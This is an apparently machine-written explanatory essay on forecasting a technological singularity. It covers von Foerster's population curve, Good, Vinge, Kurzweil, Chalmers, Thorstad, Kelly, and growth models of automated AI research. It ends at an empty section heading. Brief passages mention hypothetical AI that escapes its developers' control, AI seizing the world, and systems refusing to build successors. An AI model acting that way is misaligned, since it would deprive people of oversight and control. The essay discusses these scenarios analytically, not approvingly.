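# Forecasting the technological singularity: arguments, errors of judgement and evidence

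## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that earlier models of the future stop working. People who expect one usually reason that AI systems will take over building better AI systems, and that each round of improvement will come sooner than the one before. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks to zero.

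A famous attempt to date such a point concerned human population rather than machines. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reaches infinity on the day in the title, which has now passed.

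Their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive and t is the date in years. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November. The authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day meant nothing, and Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls it mostly a joke. The fit was no joke. The estimates strayed from the curve by only about 7 percent across nearly two thousand years. The authors also worked out how well earlier rulers could have done with the same formula and the evidence of their own day: Charlemagne would have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

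They also proposed a mechanism. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, which slows their population growth. They supposed that because people talk to each other and cooperate, a larger human population would mean better technology, better living conditions and faster population growth per head. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations and would do so for at least three more.

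The figures below compare the formula's values with World Bank population totals, taken from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The formula's values are for 1 January of each year, and the actual growth rate is the rate of change from that year's total to the next year's.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate the formula needs | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
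| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.02 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.30 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.16 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | 14% | 0.8% |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987 (listed among the replies and follow-ups in his *Papers on World Population*). The prediction overtook the real population only in the mid-1990s, about thirty years after the growth rate had stopped rising as the formula requires. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* reports that the rate peaked at over 2 percent a year in 1963, three years after the formula was published, and had dropped below 1 percent by 2020. People were having fewer children. In India, births per woman fell from 5.7 in 1950 to about 2 by 2022 (Our World in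 Data, 2022).

The population curve in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* could not have held until that date. By 2020 it required the population to double in about three and a half years, and Alexander points out that even in a Garden of Eden people could not much more than double their numbers in a generation. The curve also puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, which *Doomsday* acknowledges is longer than the universe has existed. The paper's practical advice has held up better than its date. It recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's rate at slightly less than half.

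### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues compared their hyperbolic curve with exponential and logistic curves. The three differ in how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows. In exponential growth the rate stays the same, so the doubling time is constant. In logistic growth the rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling, so an early boom levels off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle grow roughly like this. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

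Suppose three quantities all start at 100. The first doubles every ten years. The second takes ten years to double, then five years to double again, then two and a half, and so on. The third would double every ten years if nothing limited it, but it cannot exceed 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 182 |
| 15 | 283 | 400 | 239 |
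| 17.5 | 336 | 800 | 272 |
| 20 | 400 | infinite | 308 |
| 40 | 1,600 | no value | 640 |

The hyperbolic column ends at year 20 because its doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 20 years. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The exponential column has no such date, because its value is finite in every year, however large it grows.

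The three values in the year 10 row are 200, 200 and 182. With data as rough as the 1960 population estimates, a forecaster could not say with confidence which curve they were on. A few years of acceleration are consistent with all three.

### Four senses of the word

In the 1960 article, the singularity is a feature of an equation. Researchers now write equations of the same family about software, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly connects the population hyperbola to models in which AI does its own research. An infinity in such a model is best taken as a sign that the model has left the range where it applies. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues, whose equation they start from, interpret their own result this way. They likewise treat the "explosion time" in their own model as a feature of the mathematics that does not mark any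 particular level of AI ability.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting process an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid escalation of AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, and the loop itself is usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's idea does not require infinite growth. Capability could level off at a high but finite value, which would look more like the logistic column than the hyperbolic one.

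Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on what we can know. In a 1983 magazine article, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and said that past that point the world would be beyond our understanding. He developed the idea in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. If minds much better than ours are making the decisions, we cannot work out what they will decide, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next ten moves.

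In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period in which technology changes so rapidly that it transforms human life irreversibly. He extended trends, above all in the amount of computing a dollar buys, to predict that it would occur around 2045. He stated explicitly that growth rates would stay finite throughout, so his singularity is a very steep part of a curve.

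One of these ideas can be true without the others. World population grew hyperbolically for centuries with no machine improving itself. A single system far more intelligent than any person could make the future unpredictable in Vinge's sense even if progress then stopped. Kurzweil wrote at length about life after his singularity, which Vinge's idea would rule out. Popular writing still tends to treat these ideas as one. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* defines the Singularity as the point where AI passes human intelligence and improves itself faster than people can understand or control, which combines Good's idea with Vinge's. It then illustrates the pace with the fable of grains doubling on a chessboard, but that is exponential growth, which has no singularity.

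The equation is the easiest of these claims to test. Nobody will ever observe an infinity, but a hyperbola gives a value for every earlier year, so the 1960 formula could be checked against data and had visibly failed decades before its date. Kurzweil's trends also carry dates, so people can check them. Good's explosion is testable once someone settles on a measure, for example whether the time between equally large improvements shrinks as AI systems do more of the work, and by how much it would shrink without them. Vinge's horizon is the hardest to test because he gave no way to measure it. He did say in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which can turn out wrong, but that is a claim about the horizon's trigger rather than the horizon itself.

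### Forecasting an event that defeats forecasts

Vinge's sense raises a puzzle. If a singularity is the point where prediction fails, how can anyone predict it?

Distinguishing when we will reach the horizon from what lies beyond it resolves most of the puzzle. A sailor can estimate when the ship will enter a fog bank without knowing what is in the fog. Similarly, a person could give a probability that AI systems will do all AI research by some year without knowing what the world would look like two years later. The forecast has to be about something that happens before the horizon, and it has to be stated so that observers can check it before they reach the horizon.

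The remaining question is how to recognise a singularity when it arrives. One possible sign is that good forecasters, who once predicted well a year ahead, start doing no better than chance. This is measurable, but forecasts also fail for other reasons. The 1960 formula, for example, failed because growth slowed. A sensible test would require both that forecasts fail and that measured progress exceeds them.

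The date of a singularity may not become easier to predict as it approaches. Li and colleagues studied a version of the self-improvement loop in which improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises with capability. They proved that, even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model, uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink as a percentage of that time as the blow-up approaches. The percentage error is the same with about two years left as with about two weeks left. The theorem concerns an idealised model, and they present none of its dates as a forecast, but it counts against the assumption that the timing will become obvious near the end.

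### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date attached, so that someone can later score it. "There is a 20 percent chance that world population will pass 9 billion before 2035" is a forecast. We can learn a good deal about a person's accuracy from a hundred such forecasts, but little from one, since events with a 20 percent chance do happen.

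A projection works out where a trend leads if certain assumptions hold. The standard example is the United Nations' medium-fertility variant, in which world population reaches 9 billion in 2037 and 10 billion in 2061 (Our World in Data). If births fall faster than the variant assumes, the calculation is still correct even though the assumption was wrong. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, described how this suits everybody. A statistical agency cannot take responsibility for describing the future, so it takes responsibility only for the calculation and leaves readers to treat the result as a forecast, which they do because they need some picture of the future in order to act. Keyfitz noticed that even publishing a growth rate as a doubling time encourages readers to suppose that the doubling will continue, though the author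 can later deny having suggested it. The same applies to AI, where progress is often reported in doubling times.

The doomsday article was both a projection, because it extended a curve, and a forecast, because its title was a date that it claimed was accurate to within about ten years. TIME accordingly introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". The distinction evidently bothered von Foerster and his two co-authors, or their critics, because in 1962 the three returned to *Science* with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

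A scenario is a detailed story of how events might unfold, and it need not be the future its author thinks most probable. It makes the steps concrete enough to argue about. Someone who writes a scenario in which a company automates its research in March and loses control of the result in October may privately think that exact sequence has well under a one percent chance of happening. It is unfair to score such a story as a forecast unless its author has attached probabilities or dates and stands by them. It is also a mistake to treat the story's vividness as evidence.

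### Why the question is live in late 2026

People who build AI have begun to speak of the singularity in the present tense. Elon Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reports. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, in *חוקרים טוענים* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has said that we are already more or less inside it, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places us in its foothills; Srugim adds that such companies stand to profit from the idea. In late November the newsletter writer Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, made the same case from a single week of claimed mathematical and scientific results. OpenAI's safety assessments offer firmer evidence. The company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats AI self-improvement as a category of dangerous capability with two thresholds, "High"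 and the more severe "Critical". By the company's assessment, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its newest flagship model is the first it has released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. Passing that threshold does not show that self-improvement has become a runaway process. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates, from the data available in September, that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

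## Arguing from an idealised limit

Some of the best-known predictions of an intelligence explosion reason backwards to the present from what a perfected machine could do, without using trend data. Such a limit argument can still hold even if every date attached to it proves wrong. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes I. J. Good's estimate that someone was more likely than not to build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody built one, but that did not weaken his argument, because it did not imply the date.

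### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951, before Good, that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1962) added a mechanism, in which engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected science to develop explosively from there.

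The 1965 version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, dropped the lizard and kept the last step, in which a machine designs a better machine. Written out with its unstated assumptions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow minds far more capable than ours.
2. Nothing makes research stop once machines reach the human level.
3. More capable machines are better at designing machines.
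4. Development is therefore heading for machines far beyond us, and we can reason now about what they will be like.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines technological maturity as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The idea is useful because maturity can be described without knowing how a civilisation would reach it. Someone who wants to know whether a mature civilisation could settle other star systems can consult physics and ignore the next fifty years of engineering. For the same reason, the definition gives no information about what engineers will achieve in those fifty years.

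### Chalmers's version

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010), which distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timeline is far more cautious than that of most people who make the argument.

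Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly a tautology if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity.

The step from AI+ to AI++ works by mathematical induction. If the first greater-than-human machine exceeds its creator's intelligence by some ratio, and every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, then a long enough chain of machines will pass any given level of intelligence. The assumption about successors rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

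He also shows how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the human level is 100, the first four machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and no later machine passes 121.4. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but superintelligence never arrives. So the conclusion doesn't follow from better machines designing better machines unless the gains also stay large enough.

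Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, not forever. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, steady gains of 10 percent get there in 49 generations. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to produce more of itself and is linked to the abilities people care about, such as doing science. Either the self-amplification or the link could fail, and Chalmers treats these as separate obstacles.

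Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Physics and the human level

The claim about physics is the best supported of the four. Human brains are physical objects, so physics allows at least human-level thought, and Chalmers notes that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Human brains are also limited by the size of the birth canal and the energy available from food, and neither limit applies to machines.

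In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) treats a predicted infinity as a sign that the model has failed. His example is the early picture of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets and should have crashed into it in far less than a second. Physicists replaced that model. Hut is surely right to reject literally infinite intelligence, and Chalmers had already conceded the point. But Chalmers claims that the finite maximum is far above human intelligence, and Hut's example does not bear on that.

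Chalmers thinks that whether research can continue past the human level depends on the method that gets us there. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce greater intelligence. Similarly, beyond a certain point, a more accurate neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain is no cleverer. But people can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms, including the machine learning that produces today's AI. It is hard to see why the human level should be a local peak with no easy path upwards, though someone could still hold that it is.

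Research could stop because people refuse to build such systems, or because the systems refuse to build their successors. Chalmers considers these motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and an argument from physics cannot rule them out.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The claim that each generation of machines keeps improving on the last is much more vulnerable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that self-improving machines will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

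Thorstad first asks how fast intelligence would have to grow. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume even faster growth. In the model Bostrom offers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such strong claims start with a low probability and need correspondingly strong evidence.

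Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

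I think the drug figures are the more worrying ones for Good's argument, because the semiconductor case cuts both ways.

Transistor counts continued to double roughly every two years for four decades, even as research productivity fell, because the industry kept adding people and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for a human workforce it probably is. But a company can copy machine researchers, so the supply of research effort might grow very quickly. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. The dispute is then about whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, a question to address with the growth equations.

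Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. But even a tenfold acceleration of AI research would be enormous, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold if only one-hundredth of the process could not be sped up.

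Physical and financial constraints also count against explosive growth in hardware. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, chips overheat when engineers push more energy through them, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. These constraints are weaker evidence about software, where Thorstad argues only that little room for improvement remains if today's algorithms are already close to the best achievable.

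Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people believe.

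This evidence depends on the choice of units. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument for an explosion might succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad's opponents still need a measure that both grows explosively and tracks the ability to design better machines, and nobody has supplied one.

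#### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one observation. He says the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were easier to find. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with the capacity to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both criticisms seem correct, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

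Bostrom's argument has more parts. He treats the rate at which a machine's intelligence changes as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period.

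Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because engineers might quickly improve the first emulated brain, feed a system the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible as early gains but sees no reason to think they would continue all the way to superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that machines might turn their general reasoning on themselves. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope for an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

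The remaining argument is based on history. Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant amount of design effort has doubled the capability of systems every eighteen months. Under this exponential growth, a system gains more each month as it gets more capable, so each unit of improvement must require less effort, in inverse proportion to capability. If the system then supplies its own design effort in proportion to its capability, the rate of improvement rises with the square of capability, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

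The inputs to Bostrom's model are flawed. Thorstad points out that design effort was far from constant, since the research needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteen-fold, and that hardware capacity is a poor proxy for intelligence. With those corrections, recalcitrance has been rising, and the model would not yield even exponential growth.

Chalmers's paper suggests a partial answer to these objections. Thorstad's observation that growth eventually slows does not refute the proportionality thesis, because the thesis need hold only over a limited range and the slowdown might come after superintelligence. Chalmers also notes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Machines three times as capable as the best human researchers and a hundred times as fast would still transform research, even though they would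 fall well short of the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. Thorstad shows that two leading defences of sustained explosive growth do not establish it, but he does not show that it won't happen. He says that his reasons place a burden of proof on the other side rather than prove impossibility.

### Thinking and experiments

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to appeals to speed by arguing that fast thought does not produce fast results. He imagines that someone recognises a smarter-than-human AI on Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and predicts that "not much" happens the next day.

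Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Somebody has to run the experiments, and they have to wait for the cell's metabolism. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can help, but researchers must still take the time to check a simulated cell against real ones.

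A reader of Kelly's essay replied that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed computer models of the things they study. Kelly had partly anticipated this reply with his point about checking. The history of protein folding supports both. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins far faster than a laboratory can measure them, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

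A better reply is that Kelly chose his examples from medicine and physics, while an intelligence explosion would come from AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. A machine can test a new learning algorithm without waiting for cells to divide, though it needs computing power and a large training run can take months. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments and can run many at once. Kelly's objection therefore counts strongly against stories in which a new AI cures ageing within a week, but less against the idea that AI systems could improve rapidly at designing software. It also cannot support his further claim that the singularity will always retreat as we approach it, since he agrees that a superhuman AI would accelerate science.

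### Present systems and ideal optimisers

Even if machines far beyond the human level will eventually arrive, it is unclear whether thinking about them now tells us anything reliable. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, addressed this in a series of essays that began in January 2022. The introduction, *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts two approaches to the risks of future systems, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. Engineering works from the bottom up and stays anchored to today's best systems. Philosophy means reasoning about the limit of very advanced systems, and it allows thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

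Steinhardt, who came from the Engineering side, reports in *More Is Different for AI* that committed engineers tend to regard Philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers regard most engineering work as irrelevant to long-term safety. He moved towards the middle because of emergence, meaning qualitative changes that come just from making something bigger. If large systems acquire abilities that small ones lack, extending present trends will miss them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) traces the claim about language models to a 2022 paper that plotted accuracy against model size and reported sudden, unexpected jumps. It also separates emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, so a jump on some task is not by itself a step towards Good's machine.

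Reasoning about an idealised optimiser can help where extrapolation fails. For example, one can see without a large language model that a perfect optimiser whose only goal was to produce probable text would have no intrinsic reason to be truthful. But the idealisation leaves out nearly everything known about real neural networks, including the smoothness of their training and their tendency to generalise in natural ways. Steinhardt thinks people who rely on it too heavily become overly pessimistic. Early thought experiments also tended to feature one AI far more powerful than any other technology of its day, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

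He therefore averages across several anchors, as good forecasters do. In *Anchor Weights for ML* he gives a weight of 4 to current machine learning, 3 to complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. His nine weights add up to 10.7, so thought experiments make up a little under a fifth of the total. He calls the numbers rough and says the right weights depend on the question.

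A commenter on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* pointed out that all of the essay's evidence for sudden shifts came from engineering. The reply was that engineering and philosophy both have strengths and limitations, and that machine learning's default mix of about 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy should be closer to 50/50. The objection has some force, because the fact that extrapolation can miss emergent behaviour does not imply that reasoning about a perfect optimiser will catch it.

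An argument from an idealised limit may also start from the wrong model of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of superintelligence typically picture a rational agent that pursues goals, an abstraction that researchers first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes starting instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development. On that view, advanced AI could be a large collection of services with no single agent at the centre. People who agree that machine capability will approach its physical limit can therefore still disagree about what form AI will take at that point.

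### One limit, five timetables

Chalmers describes a hypothetical process in which each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first step takes two years, the next takes one, and so on. The table varies the process but keeps the limit fixed, assuming that physics allows a machine 100 times as capable as the first greater-than-human machine.

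| What happens at each generation | Time to reach 100 times |
|---|---|
| 10 percent gain, and the next machine works twice as fast | just under 4 years |
| The same, plus six months of physical testing | about 28 years |
| 10 percent gain every two years, with no change in speed | 98 years |
| 10 percent gain, but each step takes 10 percent longer than the last | about 2,100 years |
| Gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on | never |

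The statement about physics is true in every row, including the last, where the process stalls at about 21 percent above its starting point. The top row should not be taken literally, since its final machine would run more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first. But in the row below it, a modest delay of Kelly's kind, six months per generation, lengthens the process from four years to twenty-eight.

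The end state also doesn't determine the order of events. If software design follows the top row while medicine needs the six months of testing, machines reach the limit in software about 24 years before they reach it in medicine. The world during those years looks nothing like the end state, and a description of the end state alone would not reveal that such a period existed.

The table also contains no calendar date. Its times are all measured from the first greater-than-human machine, and the limit does not determine when that machine will arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based this on the history of AI research, including its many failed optimistic predictions, rather than on his argument about AI++.

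A limit argument can show that something is possible, and it can make progress towards it plausible if research continues. A forecast also requires estimates of how much each generation improves on the last and how long each one takes. Much of the practical dispute depends on those estimates. Thorstad notes that the best-known argument for human extinction by AI, which he attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies on superintelligence emerging so rapidly that a single project gains control of the world before anyone can respond. If superintelligence takes decades to emerge, rivals have time to catch up and governments have time to act, even if the resulting machines are the same.

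## The growth equations of self-improving AI

Economists have an equation for weighing Thorstad's fishing-out objection against the reply that a company can copy machine researchers. We can use it to work out how strong each effect would have to be to outweigh the other.

### Building the model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it reads

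dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of the software. Researchers usually measure it as efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given amount of computing power yields.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is effective research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their ability.
- λ (lambda) is the return to effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
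- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down as A rises. Now let AI systems do the research. If a company has a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, E = kA, where k depends on the computing power available. Putting kA in place of E gives

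dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas are harder to find. The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r. If r is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

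Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour. The company gets ever more AI researchers, but they are no more intelligent than before. A real company could also use its AI workforce to make the AI more intelligent, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### A worked example

In September 2026 Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, applied this model in a working paper. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Li and colleagues give the paper's central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.386 and the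 difference λ − β, which they call ε (epsilon), is 0.39.

Suppose that when AI takes over the research, A is growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. This is ln 2 / 4.5, or about 0.154 per month. The equation then reaches infinity after

1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

The first doubling takes 3.94 months, a little less than 4.5, because growth speeds up along the way. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore take 3.94, 3.01, 2.29, 1.75 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into the 16.65 months.

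Chan and colleagues calculate this slightly differently. They let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months and add up nine doublings, which gives about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The press reported this figure widely. For instance, Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if there were no obstacles, so that a year's research would take about five weeks.

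The table below shows three versions of the model that differ only in λ. All three start from A = 1 with the same initial growth rate, and β is 1.01 in each.

| Months after full automation | r = 1.386 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 26 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 12 | 9.0 |
| 24 | no value | 40 | 23 |
| 60 | no value | 10,300 | 680 |

At r = 0.9 each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. The first takes 4.7 months and the tenth almost nine. There is no singularity, but software still improves 680-fold in five years, so progress can be dramatic even when r is below 1. At r = 1.05 the equation reaches a singularity, but only after nearly eleven years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, whatever its value today.

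The estimate of 1.40 for λ looks odd, because Ord describes λ as at most 1. His reason is that extra researchers get in each other's way, whereas a value of 1.40 means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. The high estimate is less damaging than it seems, because historical data mostly constrain the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ would probably require a lower β too.

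### Explosive growth without a singularity

In the standard model, growth that outpaces every exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord's paper, from August 2026, shows that this is a result of writing growth as a power of A. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With Chan and colleagues' values the exponent is 1.39, which is easy to confuse with their ratio of 1.386.)

Suppose growth follows some other rule, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes time dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over all higher levels. If this integral is finite, there is a singularity. It is finite for f(A) = A^1.39 but infinite for f(A) = A·log A, even though A·log A eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of A.

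Under the rule dA/dt = A·log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. For example, if A starts at 10 and takes a year to reach 100, it will reach 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10 million billion after four. Growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite on every date.

Growth could follow such a rule if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. But it lies in a very narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and Ord says it would be little more than a footnote if feedback loops took no time.

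#### Generation time

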